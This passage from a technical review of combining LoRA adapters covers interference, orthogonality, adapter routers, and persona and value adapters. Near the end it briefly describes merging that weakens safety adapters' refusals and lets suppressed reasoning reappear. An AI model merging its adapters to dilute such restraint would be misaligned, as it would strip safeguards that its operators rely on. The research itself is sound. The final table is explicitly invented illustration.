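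An experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B compared a programming and safety pair of adapters with a programming and mathematics pair, after rescaling all the updates to the same size. The discrepancy was larger for the pair with the safety adapter, by 6.0 percentage points on programming prompts, 7.6 points on general instructions and only 0.1 points on mathematics prompts.

The format of the prompt also affected the result. On a public set of programming prompts, the difference between the pairs was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the instruction format used to train the adapters, and rose to 12.5 in a chat format that the adapters had not seen in training. The adapters' weights, and therefore the angles between their subspaces, were the same in all three tests, so the angles cannot explain why the result changed.

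These experiments measure only whether two adapters' effects add up. Interference is broader than that, because one adapter can change another's answers even when their effects add up perfectly. The difference between the pairs also did not appear reliably in programming tests that run the generated code, so it may not always affect whether an answer is correct.

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) similarly cites evidence that incompatible internal representations predict when a merged model fails, whereas conflicts between parameters do not. Its own experiments trace interference to the small part of the merged model's activations that is not a combination of the separate models' activations. The direction of this part matters more than its size, so a small overall disturbance can still do damage.

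### Two facts that do not combine

People sometimes expect combined adapters to do more than keep working individually. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to pause work on new ways of combining adapters until they understand when combining them works. Their main example is a two-step question. One adapter stores the invented fact that Narik's spouse is Frosk, and another stores that Frosk was born in Mumbai. The model is asked where Narik's spouse was born.

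Chen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, summing two such adapters does not produce the correct answer. In the notation used here, the argument is:

1. Let v₁ be the activation for "Narik, spouse". To replace the base model's old answer with Frosk, the first adapter must satisfy B₁A₁v₁ = e(Frosk) − e(old spouse), where e(·) is the output direction for a name.
2. Of all the rank-1 adapters that do this, the one with the smallest weights has an input factor that points along v₁. Its update is B₁A₁ = (e(Frosk) − e(old spouse)) v₁ᵀ / ‖v₁‖².
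3. The second adapter has the same form. It points along v₂, the activation for "Frosk, birthplace", and replaces the old birthplace with Mumbai.
4. The two-step question produces a third activation, u. It shares "Narik" and "spouse" with v₁, and "birthplace" with v₂, so both adapters respond to it.
5. Together they add c₁(e(Frosk) − e(old spouse)) + c₂(e(Mumbai) − e(old birthplace)), where c₁ = v₁ᵀu / ‖v₁‖² and c₂ = v₂ᵀu / ‖v₂‖². Neither coefficient is zero.

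The output is therefore a mixture of Frosk and Mumbai. The second adapter does not use the first one's result, because both act on the same activation at the same time. It responds to the word "birthplace", so it would also push the answer towards Mumbai if the question were about somebody else's spouse. Giving the second adapter more weight could make the model answer Mumbai here, but for the wrong reason, and the same weights would fail on other questions.

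Orthogonality also helps little in this example. In the simplified model, different names have orthogonal output directions, so if the two new answers and the two old ones are four different names, B₁ and B₂ are exactly orthogonal, but the answer is still a mixture.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. The model has one layer and one attention head, which gives equal weight to the earlier tokens. Only its final matrix is adapted, and the layer is extremely wide. A real language model has many layers, and the theorem does not rule out that an early layer could identify Frosk and a later one could look up the birthplace.

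Chen and colleagues therefore tested models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They built 100 chains of two facts, each in 50 phrasings, and trained separate adapters for the first and second steps. They combined the two either by averaging or with Arrow, a routing method that weights adapters by how well their main input direction matches each token. The table gives the percentage of correct two-step answers for chains with real names but false facts.

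| Adapters | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two single-step adapters, averaged | 3.9 | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Two single-step adapters, routed | 1.0 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| One adapter trained on both steps | 7.8 | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| One adapter trained on the two-step answers | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With only the two single-step adapters, accuracy stayed below 10% for every model and every set of names, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

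The third row shows that interference is not the main cause. A single adapter that had learned both facts, with no other adapter to interfere with it, still failed on about nine questions out of ten. The model could not compose the facts by using one to find the other. Neither adapter had taught it to do this, and separating the subspaces cannot correct this.

Chen and colleagues raised accuracy on the original chains by adding worked examples to both adapters' training data. These examples used different, invented names and wrote out the first answer before going on to the second step. With routing, accuracy rose to between 73.5% and 95.1%, depending on the model. Examples that gave only the final answer left it between 1% and 11.8%. Writing out the first answer, "Frosk", turns the second step into an ordinary single-step question, which the second adapter can answer.

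Averaging these better-trained adapters still worked much less well than routing between them. On Qwen2.5-14B, the same adapters reached 94.1% accuracy with routing and 10.8% with averaging. Dilution or crosstalk could explain this second gap, because the adapters could compose the facts when the router chose between them.

Chen and colleagues trained two adapters on easier versions of a set of school mathematics problems and tested them together on a harder version. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 68% of the harder problems without adapters, 34% with the average of both and 27% with routing. With the adapters, a smaller model in the same family stopped writing solutions as computer code and made more calculation errors. These results are similarly ambiguous because the comparison does not include either adapter alone on the harder problems, so the loss may come from the adapters' training rather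 than from combining them.

### One sum for seven base models

Near-orthogonal adapters sometimes coexist almost perfectly, but that does not prove orthogonality is the reason. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) studied seven versions of the image model CLIP with the same design but different pretrained weights. For each of eight classification tasks, they trained one rank-16 adapter per base model, summed the seven adapters, and applied the sum unchanged to every base model.

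| Adapter applied | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.85 |
| The base model's own adapter | 90.34 |
| Sum of all seven adapters | 90.06 |
| Sum of the other six adapters | 59.91 |
| One adapter trained jointly for all seven base models | 89.34 |

The six adapters trained for other base models had almost no effect, either alone or alongside the base model's own adapter. All seven were nearly orthogonal to one another. The average absolute cosine similarity between updates for different base models was 0.0013, compared with 0.424 between two adapters trained for the same base model and task from different random starts. Different random starting values alone therefore cannot explain the low similarity across base models.

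Watanabe and colleagues say that orthogonality alone does not explain why the adapters coexist. They point to the last row of the table, where a single adapter trained for all seven base models together worked almost as well as seven separate ones. The base models can therefore all use the same update. The foreign adapters may have had little effect partly because each one was trained for a different base model. An explanation would also have to show which directions each base model is sensitive to, which the experiment did not measure.

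This result offers only limited reassurance about many adapters on one base model. Each base model here seems to respond mainly to the adapter trained for it, and adapters that share a base model can't be kept apart in this way. Watanabe and colleagues also warn that small effects of foreign adapters could add up in larger collections.

### The case for orthogonal methods

Benchmark gains such as O-LoRA's on T5-large are some evidence for orthogonal training, although smaller updates may account for part of those gains.

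There is also evidence that large overlaps do harm. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Xiong and colleagues increased the cosine similarity between updates while keeping each one's performance on its own task the same, and the merged model failed. This is compatible with the fact-learning result, because adapters that point in very similar directions can ruin a merge even if it matters little whether an overlap is 0.008 or 0.003.

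A more fundamental reply is that critics are testing the wrong kind of orthogonality. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, considers a model with fixed features and a trainable linear layer on top. After the model has learned task A perfectly, training on task B changes the weights by Δ. The loss on task A then rises by exactly

½ ΔᵀΣ_AΔ

where Σ_A records how strongly task A's data activate each direction. If ΔᵀΣ_AΔ is zero, the model forgets nothing.

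Suppose task A's data have a strength of 4 along the first direction and 0.01 along the second, and the weights (1, 1) solve the task. The update (1, −1) is orthogonal to those weights but raises the loss by ½(4 + 0.01) = 2.005. The update (0, 1) raises it by only 0.005, even though it is not orthogonal to the weights, because task A's data are weak in that direction. Ordinary orthogonality is the right condition only when the data are equally strong in every direction.

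Störk tested this idea by merging models for images of digits at five rotations. A merge that accounted for Σ reached an accuracy of 0.885, close to the 0.903 of separate models. InfLoRA and OSRM follow the same principle, though OSRM recovered less than half of the loss from merging language models.

Rahimi Azghan and colleagues instead freeze the large factors of every adapter to a common set of orthogonal directions and train only a small matrix between them. The inner product of two adapters' outputs then depends only on these small matrices, so a penalty on the matrices limits it directly. But orthogonal outputs can still change the result, as in the earlier rank-1 example.

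Störk's analysis also finds that no constraint can solve the case where two tasks use the same direction but need different weights along it, because every update that fully learns the second task damages the first. The utilitarian adapter U and the deontological adapter D from the earlier example are close to this case, because the same question about lying activates both and they require opposite answers.

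Reducing a large overlap between subspaces can reduce interference, and it works best when the constraint accounts for the activations each adapter will receive. No experiment described here shows that separate subspaces are enough to keep behaviours separate. In several, behaviours mixed or failed to combine even though the adapters were already nearly or exactly orthogonal.

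## Does activating only the relevant adapters avoid the problem?

Activating only the relevant adapters reduces interference, but the system may pick the wrong ones. For task adapters, the benefit usually outweighs this risk. Value adapters are much harder to choose automatically, because a question seldom shows which values the answer should reflect.

Routing falls between swapping adapters and summing them. The operator can store hundreds of adapters and use a rule, called a router, to select a few for each input. If k of N adapters are active, each receives crosstalk from k − 1 others instead of N − 1. Selecting only one adapter avoids crosstalk, but if the adapter changes between messages, the key-value cache can still contain entries computed with the previous one.

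### One router in full

*LoRA on the Go* describes a router called LoGo, which needs no training. It assumes that an adapter is relevant to an input if it responds strongly to it. For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Activation: run the prompt through the model once with all N adapters attached. Take the last token's activation h as it enters the last layer, and compute each adapter's output for the query matrix there, oᵢ = BᵢAᵢh.
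2. Score: measure the length of each output, sᵢ = ‖oᵢ‖. A second version scores an adapter more highly when a few entries dominate its output.
3. Selection: keep the 20 adapters with the highest scores.
4. Weights: divide each score by the total for the selected adapters, wᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ.
5. Weighted sum: generate the answer with Σᵢ wᵢBᵢAᵢ added to the base weights.

Suppose four adapters have outputs of length 6, 3, 2 and 1, and the router keeps the top two. Their weights are 2/3 and 1/3, so they contribute outputs of length 4 and 1. The first output was twice as long as the second and is now four times as long, because an output's length also determines its weight.

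The weights LoGo gives the selected adapters always add up to 1, so it can dilute them as averaging does. If all 20 selected adapters had the same score, each would act at a twentieth of its strength.

*LoRA on the Go* tested the method with 260 adapters, each for a different language task, on three base models with seven or eight billion parameters. Scoring took about 0.005 seconds per adapter, or 1.3 seconds for the whole collection. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The rows use different scoring scales, so scores are comparable only within a row.

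| Tests | Base model | Top adapter alone | 20 adapters, equal weights | 20 adapters, LoGo weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 27.3 | 43.3 | 33.9 | 38.3 |
| Translation | 24.5 | 23.3 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Writing text from structured data | 46.4 | 40.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Answering questions from memory | 40.4 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 34.0 | 35.8 | 33.0 | 35.9 |

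The paper concludes that combining several adapters consistently beats using only the top one. The table supports this for three of the five groups. On the reasoning puzzles, the top adapter alone scored 5 points higher than the weighted sum, and on the sentence judgements the two scored the same.

Routing can also lower scores when the collection lacks a suitable adapter. The collection had no adapter for QNLI, one of the sentence-judgement tests, and LoGo scored 16.3 on it, compared with 31.0 for the base model.

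### Do the selected adapters oppose one another?

*LoRA on the Go* checked for interference by comparing the outputs of the 20 selected adapters in pairs. About 16% of the pairs (about 30 of the 190 for each input) had a negative cosine similarity, meaning their outputs pointed in partly opposite directions. The paper takes this low share, together with stable benchmark scores, as a sign that destructive interference is not a dominant effect.

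The figure shows that the selected adapters mostly push in similar directions, since about half of all pairs would be negative if the directions were unrelated. It is weaker evidence that interference is minor, because a cosine of −0.01 counts the same as one of −0.9 and the count leaves out the adapters' weights. One strongly opposed pair with large weights could do more damage than 30 slightly opposed pairs.

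Adapters can interfere even when their outputs agree, because together they can push an answer further than any one of them would. A direct test would compare each adapter's behaviour alone with its behaviour in the mixture. The closest available comparison is between the mixture and the top adapter. The mixture did worse on the reasoning puzzles, but dilution could also explain that.

The paper also argues that unrelated adapters receive weights near zero. This is true of the 240 adapters that the router discards, which get a weight of exactly zero. But among the 20 it selects, an adapter with half the top score still gets half the top weight.

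### Choosing adapters by direction

The Arrow router comes from *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (2024). For each adapter, it finds the unit vector v that maximizes ‖BAv‖, which is the input direction the adapter amplifies most. At every layer, it compares the token's activation only with this direction.

*SpectR* (2025) introduced a router that uses all of each adapter's directions. According to *SEQR* (2025), SpectR rewrites each update so that the output directions are orthogonal and have length 1, then measures the response on the input side. The result equals ‖BᵢAᵢh‖, which is LoGo's length score applied to every token in every layer. SpectR takes about r times as much computation as Arrow. *SEQR* also describes a compromise called LAG, which shortlists adapters with Arrow and ranks them with SpectR's rule.

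In *LoRAWeaver*, D Souza, Jackson and colleagues (2026) argue that the direction of an adapter's output identifies the right adapter better than the output's length does. Their router needs about 20 examples from each adapter's training data. It averages the examples' activations to get μᵢ and stores the direction of BᵢAᵢμᵢ as the adapter's prototype. For a new prompt with average activation h̄, an adapter's score is the cosine between BᵢAᵢh̄ and its prototype. The router keeps the three highest-scoring adapters and gives more weight to those with higher scores.

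It repeats this selection for every adapted weight matrix, so different layers can use different adapters. On Llama-2-7B, with two adapted matrices in each of 32 layers, it makes 64 selections per prompt. Using one selection for the whole model gave the lowest score in a comparison that varied how many layers had their own selection. Replacing the cosine with output length lowered the average score by 13.3 points.

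### How much is lost against the right adapter?

D Souza and colleagues used 48 public rank-6 adapters for language tasks to compare their router with an oracle, which always selects the adapter trained for the task. LoRARetriever is a router with a separately trained retrieval model.

| Selection | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 58.2 | 62.7 |
| LoRARetriever | 52.1 | 54.6 |
| LoRAWeaver | 50.2 | 56.9 |
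| SpectR | 48.2 | 46.7 |
| LoGo, scored by length | 46.0 | 50.9 |
| LoRAWeaver, right adapter removed | 47.7 | 54.5 |

LoRAWeaver scored 8.0 points below the oracle on the smaller model and 5.8 below on the larger. Removing the right adapter from the collection lowered its score by only about another 2.5 points, so the router was getting little extra benefit from that adapter even when it was available. The comparison does not include the base model, so it does not show what share of the adapters' total benefit the router preserved.

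The loss varied by task. On Llama-2-7B, the main score for writing text from structured data fell from 63.4 with the oracle to 44.8, while sentiment recognition fell only from 90.0 to 89.0. On one set of science questions, LoRAWeaver scored higher than the oracle on the larger model, 70.0 to 66.0. D Souza and colleagues suggest that combining different adapters in different layers helped.

Routers that compare the prompt's text with examples from each task can come closer to the oracle. In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026) represent each task by the average embedding of some sample questions. An embedding is a list of numbers that captures a text's meaning. Their router finds the three tasks most similar to the prompt and mixes the best adapter for each. With 48 adapters, it reached 101.2% of the oracle's performance on Llama-2-7B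 and 98.8% on Llama-2-13B. The same calculation applied to D Souza and colleagues' scores gives about 91% and 95%.

The router can average above 100% and still do worse than the oracle on some tasks. On Llama-2-7B, it scored 63.0 against the oracle's 51.0 at working out what a pronoun refers to, which made up for losses elsewhere. The oracle is also not the best possible choice, since picking whichever adapter did best on each task's sample questions reached 104.4%.

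Mixing several adapters helped most when the right one was missing. Without it, three adapters together reached 88.4% of the oracle's performance on the smaller model, compared with 81.8% for a single adapter. When the right adapter was available, a single adapter reached 99.0%.

Dhasade and colleagues also replaced the 48 adapters with 1,567 public ones of mixed quality. Performance without samples from the target task was 85.7%, only slightly below the 88.4% for the smaller collection. However, a preliminary search had already found the best adapter for each known task, so the router chose among fewer than 50 tasks for each prompt rather than among all 1,567 adapters.

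### Learned gates for continual learning

GainLoRA, the gated method from Liang and Li mentioned earlier, is a router for continual learning. It trains a small network called a gate alongside each new adapter. The gate takes the average embedding of the prompt's tokens and produces a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the adapter's output. The new gate should stay near 0 on old tasks.

The last step of the gate turns a number b into

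a = |2/(1 + e⁻ᵇ) − 1|

which is 0 when b is 0 and approaches 1 as b moves away from 0 in either direction. To keep b close to 0 on old tasks, Liang and Li apply the projection described earlier for InfLoRA to the gate instead of the adapter. It removes the main directions of the old tasks' signals from the starting values of the gate's last layer and from every later change to the gate.

After 15 tasks, the last gate's outputs clustered near 0 for the old tasks and near 1 for the new one. On a varied sequence of 15 tasks, adding gates to O-LoRA raised the average score from 26.4 to 47.8 on T5-large and from 39.4 to 51.1 on Llama-2-7B. On 15 classification tasks, T5-large gained only 2.4 and 4.8 points in two task orders.

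The constraints on the gates produced this benefit. Without the constraints, the score on the varied sequence was 26.3 on T5-large, about the same as with no gates. Liang and Li acknowledge that the constraints may accumulate as tasks are added and make new tasks harder to learn. If a new task's prompts resemble those of earlier tasks, the constraints also limit how far the gate can open for the new task.

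### Selection error

A router replaces some interference with selection error, the loss from choosing unsuitable adapters. Suppose the right adapter outscores any given rival 99% of the time, and these comparisons are independent. The chance that it ranks first among N adapters is then 0.99^(N−1). The table also shows a more accurate router.

| Adapters | Right choice, 99% per rival | Right choice, 99.9% per rival |
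|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 260 | 7% | 77% |

In practice, an ambiguous prompt is hard to match with any adapter, so the errors overlap and accuracy would probably fall more slowly. The example still shows why a router that works with ten adapters may fail with hundreds.

More similar adapters are harder to tell apart. In *SpectR*'s experiments, a choice counted as correct if the right adapter was among the top four. SpectR was more accurate than Arrow on distinctive tasks, by up to 24 percentage points, but not on the most similar ones. Arrow's accuracy was lower on average and did not seem to depend on similarity.

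Choosing the wrong task adapter also tends to lower the score less when that adapter is similar to the right one. Suppose the right adapter scores 80, a similar one 78 and an unrelated one 50. A router that chooses correctly 61% of the time averages 79.2 if it otherwise chooses the similar adapter, and 68.3 if it otherwise chooses the unrelated one.

*LoRA on the Go* measured how choosing an unrelated adapter affects accuracy. On medical questions, the medical adapter raised accuracy from 0.5% to 63.1%, while adapters for mathematics and creative writing left it at 0.5% and 0.6%. On school mathematics, the wrong adapters lowered accuracy from 3.8% to 2.4% and 1.4%. In this small test, choosing the wrong adapter mainly meant losing the benefit of the right one.

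The base model can also act as the router by reading a description of each adapter. *Adaptive Minds* (Shekar and Krishnan, 2025) reports 100% correct choices among five adapters and 98.3% among 30. The second figure is 59 correct choices out of 60, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 91% to nearly 100%. Where several adapters covered the same subject, any suitable one counted as correct. The two tests used different base models and prompts, and Shekar and Krishnan did not test hundreds of overlapping adapters.

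They found that this router depends on the wording of the prompt. One of their adapters translates questions into SPARQL, a language for querying databases. The question "Who was Caspar David Friedrich's student?" could call for either a plain answer or a database query, and its wording doesn't indicate which the user wants. The router usually left such questions to the base model. However, their results table lists 95% correct routing for this kind of question, which is hard to reconcile with that description.

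### Why values are harder to route

Value adapters have this problem all the time, as the earlier protective-lie example showed. If users are equally likely to want the utilitarian adapter U or the deontological adapter D, a router given only the question cannot pick the right one more often than chance. With 19 equally likely value adapters, one for each of Schwartz's values, it would be right about 5% of the time.

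Better scoring would not solve this. LoGo would favour whichever of the two adapters produced the longer output. LoRAWeaver would probably give both a high score, because both were trained on that kind of question. If D were trained after U in continual learning, GainLoRA's constraints would tend to close D's gate on the questions D is meant to answer. These are predictions from the three methods' formulas, and none of the methods' experiments used opposing value adapters.

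Routing mistakes would also do more harm than they do with similar task adapters, because U and D give opposite answers. If the router selected both in uncertain cases, the interference would return.

A stated profile of the user can supply the missing information. *CuMA* (2026) describes a system that uses details such as a person's country, religion and age to route among adapters for cultural values. The system writes the profile as a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", and converts it into an embedding for the router. Similar profiles have similar embeddings, which is meant to let the system handle groups that were absent from its training.

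A demographic profile is a poor substitute for asking people what they value. Two people with the same country, religion and age may disagree about protective lies, but a router given only these facts must select the same adapters for both. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found a related problem in language models that had no adapters but received demographic profiles in their prompts. The profiles brought five of seven models closer to the average values of the user's group. Within two model families, the larger models benefited more, which the paper attributes to more precise use of demographic stereotypes.

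If the user or operator names a value adapter, the router does not need to infer which one to use. The system loads only that adapter, which is swapping and has the limits already described. If the user instead asks for a blend of values, or a router adds a mathematics adapter to the chosen value adapter, several adapters are active at once and crosstalk returns.

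## Do adapters for values, personas and preferences change one another's behaviour?

Adapters for personas and preferences can change one another's behaviour when an operator combines them, but there is little direct evidence of how much. Most of the experiments concern style, such as warmth or brevity, and very few concern values, such as what people owe one another. They also tend to measure whether a combined model suits a user better than a single adapter does, rather than how much of each adapter's behaviour the combined model keeps.

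### Four persona adapters on one model

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, trained four rank-32 adapters for Qwen3-4B:

- Warm answers are relaxed and show care for the person's feelings.
- Impersonal answers are professional and leave out opinions, compliments and small talk.
- Concise answers use plain words and stop once they have answered the question.
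- Thorough answers explain the reasoning and set out more than one option where there is a choice.

Warm and impersonal are opposite voices, and concise and thorough are opposite depths. During training, a second language model criticised each adapter's answers. The frozen base model then received the criticism and a description of the persona, and the adapter, which received neither, learned to match the base model's token probabilities.

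Shen and colleagues then tested three ways of combining adapters on 100 requests that each called for one voice and one depth, such as a friendly, short answer. They compared the resulting answers with those of the base model, which had no adapters but was prompted with both persona descriptions. Another language model judged which answer suited the user better, and a tie counted as half a win.

| Combination | Win rate against prompting (%) | 95% confidence interval |
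|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two requested adapters | 39 | 30–48 |
| Average of the two requested adapters | 50 | 42–59 |
| Signed weights on all four adapters | 70 | 62–78 |

Summing the adapters at full strength did worse than describing the personas in the prompt. The signed rule did best. It also uses the adapters for the two traits the user did not ask for. For a warm and concise answer, it weights the warm and concise adapters at 0.75 each and the impersonal and thorough adapters at −0.25 each. The 70% figure is somewhat inflated because Shen and colleagues used half of these requests to choose how strongly to apply the voice adapters in thorough answers.

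The algebra suggests why signed weights might help. Suppose all four adapters share a part c, perhaps habits they picked up from the same kind of training, and opposites differ only in the sign of their remaining part. Warm is then c + v, impersonal c − v, concise c + d and thorough c − d. The three combinations for a warm and concise answer work out as

- sum: 2c + v + d
- average: c + ½v + ½d
- signed weights: 0.75(c + v) − 0.25(c − v) + 0.75(c + d) − 0.25(c − d) = c + v + d

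Summing the adapters doubles the part they share, and averaging them halves the two parts that make the personas distinctive. The signed rule keeps all three parts at their original strength. Real adapters are unlikely to mirror each other this neatly, and the experiment did not test this explanation.

Shen and colleagues compared the signed mixture with each of its two main adapters alone on new requests. The table covers the 222 requests for which their router picked the right pair. Each figure is uncertain by roughly ten points either way.

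| Requested pair | Mixture's win rate against the voice adapter (%) | Mixture's win rate against the depth adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and concise | 89 | 72 |
| Warm and thorough | 81 | 47 |
| Impersonal and concise | 51 | 53 |
| Impersonal and thorough | 66 | 63 |

The warm and concise adapters combined well. When asked for five benefits of working from home, the model gave a bare list with the concise adapter and wrote 129 words with the warm one. With the two mixed, it gave a short list in friendly wording, which the judge preferred to both other answers.

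These win rates do not measure how much one adapter changed another's behaviour. A mixture's answers could be much less warm than the warm adapter's and still win, because they are also shorter and the user wanted both warmth and brevity. To detect the loss of warmth, the judge would have to rate warmth separately.

The weaker results are ambiguous too. The impersonal and concise adapters both skip small talk, so either one alone gives the user most of what the pair would. A win rate near 50% therefore need not mean that they interfered. For warm and thorough answers, the mixture gives the warm adapter a weight of only 0.375. The mixture may have added too little warmth to beat the thorough adapter, or the warmth may have made the answers less thorough.

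The personas also leave out most of what people mean by values. The requests came from PRISM, which *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes as a preference dataset with a special focus on values and controversial opinions. Shen and colleagues kept only the users' preferences about style and excluded those about topics, accuracy, honesty, safety and respect. Ryan and colleagues distinguish personalising what a model says, which includes opinions and values, from personalising how it says it. The four adapters mostly do the latter. The impersonal one comes closest to a value adapter because it avoids taking sides.

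Shen and colleagues also tested swapping between two tutoring adapters for Llama-3.1-8B, one that explains the material and one that asks questions. A simulated student changed preference partway through the lesson, and an ideal router switched adapters on the same turn. One turn after a switch from explaining to asking, 78.6% of the student's replies contained no objection, compared with 69.6% when the asking adapter had been active from the start. For a switch from asking to explaining, the corresponding figures were 70.8% and 71.0%.

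There is no sign here that the earlier adapter made the later one teach worse. But the adapter that was active throughout had taught in a way the student disliked during the first part of the lesson, which could have lowered its later score and hidden a small carry-over. The real router made a larger difference, never switching to the newly suitable adapter in 338 of 1,000 lessons.

### Merging preferences and personality traits

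In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) merged models trained for different preferences. They trained a version of Tulu-7B for each preference in three opposing pairs: elementary or expert, concise or informative, and friendly or unfriendly. They then took a weighted average of the parameters of three models, one from each pair, which gave eight combinations.

In human comparisons, the merged models beat the original model 60.6% of the time, excluding ties. They came fairly close to a single model trained on all eight combinations together, winning 43.8% of the time according to people and 53.0% according to GPT-4.

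However, the scoring could hide the loss of a preference. An answer received 1, 0 or −1 for each of the three preferences, depending on whether it was better than, equal to or worse than its rival, and it won if the total was positive. A merged model that had become less friendly could therefore still win by being more expert and more concise.

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) measured each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) separately. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately for a high and a low level of each trait, then subtracted the original weights to get a personality vector. Each vector plays the same role as an adapter's ΔW, although it need not have low rank.

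As the strength of a single trait vector rose from 0.1 to 2, the model's score for that trait on a personality questionnaire rose or fell, with a correlation above 0.9 between strength and score. Sun and colleagues then added five vectors at once, one for each trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. The correlation fell to an average of 0.58, ranging from 0.42 for neuroticism to 0.69 for conscientiousness. DARE, which randomly deletes vector entries before merging, raised the average to 0.65.

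The two tests used different ranges of strength, which may explain part of what looks like strong interference. The model became worse at following instructions when the five strengths added up to more than 2, so Sun and colleagues limited each one to 0.4. A narrower range lowers a correlation because random variation then accounts for more of the difference between scores. Suppose the correlation for one vector is 0.95 over strengths from −2 to 2, where negative numbers stand for the low version of the trait. If the effect is linear and the random variation stays the same, using only strengths from −0.4 to 0.4 would reduce the correlation to about 0.57.

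The correlation could therefore drop from above 0.9 to 0.58 without any interference between traits. Testing a single vector over the narrow range, with and without the other four, would show whether adding them lowers its correlation. The limit on total strength is clearer evidence that the traits compete, because each trait has to be weaker when the operator combines more of them.

### Adapters for individual users

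Personalisation can also mean training a separate adapter for each user. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) examined how much such adapters have in common. It used LaMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model can predict a user's output from that user's history, for example which of 15 labels the user would choose. LaMP does not measure values, and an adapter could learn a user's favourite phrases without learning anything about their moral views.

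For each adapted weight matrix, the analysis had three steps:

1. Scale all the users' updates to the same size.
2. Find the 32 output directions that together capture the most of these updates, leaving out a group of users.
3. Measure how much of each left-out user's update lies along those directions, ‖QᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖², where the columns of Q are the 32 directions.

Across four tasks, the 32 directions captured 54.1% to 67.9% of the left-out updates' squared size, which Sui and colleagues call energy. Random directions captured 0.78% (32 out of 4,096).

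Much of this sharing has little to do with the users. Sui and colleagues also shuffled the training examples into random groups and trained an adapter on each group as if it were one person. The main directions of these adapters still captured 37.7% to 53.6% of the real users' updates, while the real users' directions captured 14.3 to 21.0 percentage points more. The part that the random groups also captured probably comes from the common task, base model and training procedure.

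Like the shared subspaces described earlier, these directions save storage but leave little room for orthogonal adapters. Sui and colleagues saved even more storage by training shared components on many users and then fitting eight numbers to each new user, compared with 4.19 million in a private adapter. Their method scored better than private adapters on all six tasks tested.

Summing adapters is risky because there is little room to keep their outputs separate. An adapter with 4.19 million parameters in these matrices has rank 8, so at most four such adapters could have orthogonal outputs within 32 directions. If two adapters' outputs each have 60% of their squared length spread evenly over those directions, the typical size of the cosine between them is √(0.6²/32), or about 0.11, compared with 0.016 for random directions in the whole space.

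Overlap does no harm if both users need the same change, but a further analysis suggests that they often don't. Sui and colleagues calculated how strengthening each of eight shared directions in a user's adapter would affect its predictions, then ranked the directions by that effect. On two tasks, the average rank correlation was 0.145 and 0.400 between queries from the same user, compared with 0.008 and 0.059 between queries from different users. Knowing which directions help one user is therefore almost no use for predicting which ones help another. Because the analysis varies each adapter by itself, it doesn't measure the effect of adding one user's adapter to another's.

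### When suppressed reasoning returns

*Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, mentioned earlier, seems to describe two adapters that behave well separately and badly together. It combines a medical-knowledge adapter with an instruction-following adapter for Qwen3-14B, using the weights

W₀ + αΔW_medical + (1 − α)ΔW_instruction

The instruction adapter suppresses the model's tendency to write out its reasoning. As α increases, the reasoning reappears, even when the prompt forbids it. The paper reports 3 to 15 times as much of this leakage after merging.

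That ratio, however, compares the medical adapter alone (α = 1) with the instruction adapter alone (α = 0), and does not describe a mixture. The medical adapter already leaks by itself, so this is not a case of two adapters that behave well separately but badly together.

Dilution could explain the leakage in real mixtures. At α = 0.6, the instruction adapter acts at 40% of its strength, while the base model's tendency to write out its reasoning remains intact in W₀. That tendency can be strong, since the related Qwen3-8B, without any adapters, showed signs of reasoning in 64% to 72% of its answers to a prompt that strictly prohibited them. Testing the instruction adapter alone at 40% strength would show how much the medical adapter adds to the leakage. According to the paper, the adapters' training data may also contain written-out reasoning, so the medical adapter may have learned some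 of this tendency directly.

The paper attributes the leakage to a conflict in the last 6 to 10 layers. In its test, removing one direction from a model's scores for possible next tokens cut violations of the no-reasoning rule from over 80% to under 35%. The result comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason, not from the merged Qwen3-14B. It shows that this direction affects whether reasoning appears, but not that merging created a conflict in those layers.

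Value adapters that restrain the base model could be vulnerable in the same way. If an adapter is trained to prevent flattery or harmful advice, averaging it with others weakens the restraint but not the base model's underlying tendency. The loss of refusals in Zhang and colleagues' merged safety adapters fits this pattern.

### A behavioural response matrix

An operator can record how value adapters affect one another in a behavioural response matrix. Its entry (i, j) is the change in value i when adapter j is added. Let sᵢ(S) be the model's score for value i when the set S of adapters is active, and let ∅ mean no adapters. The entries are

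Mᵢᵢ = sᵢ({i}) − sᵢ(∅)

Mᵢⱼ = sᵢ({i, j}) − sᵢ({i}) when j differs from i

The diagonal entries show the effect of each adapter alone. The off-diagonal entries measure interference by comparing adapter i's effect when another adapter is active with its effect alone.

The following scores for the utilitarian adapter U, the deontological adapter D and the virtue adapter V are invented. They run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the model's answers fit each moral outlook.

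| Active adapters | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| U | 80 | 10 | 45 |
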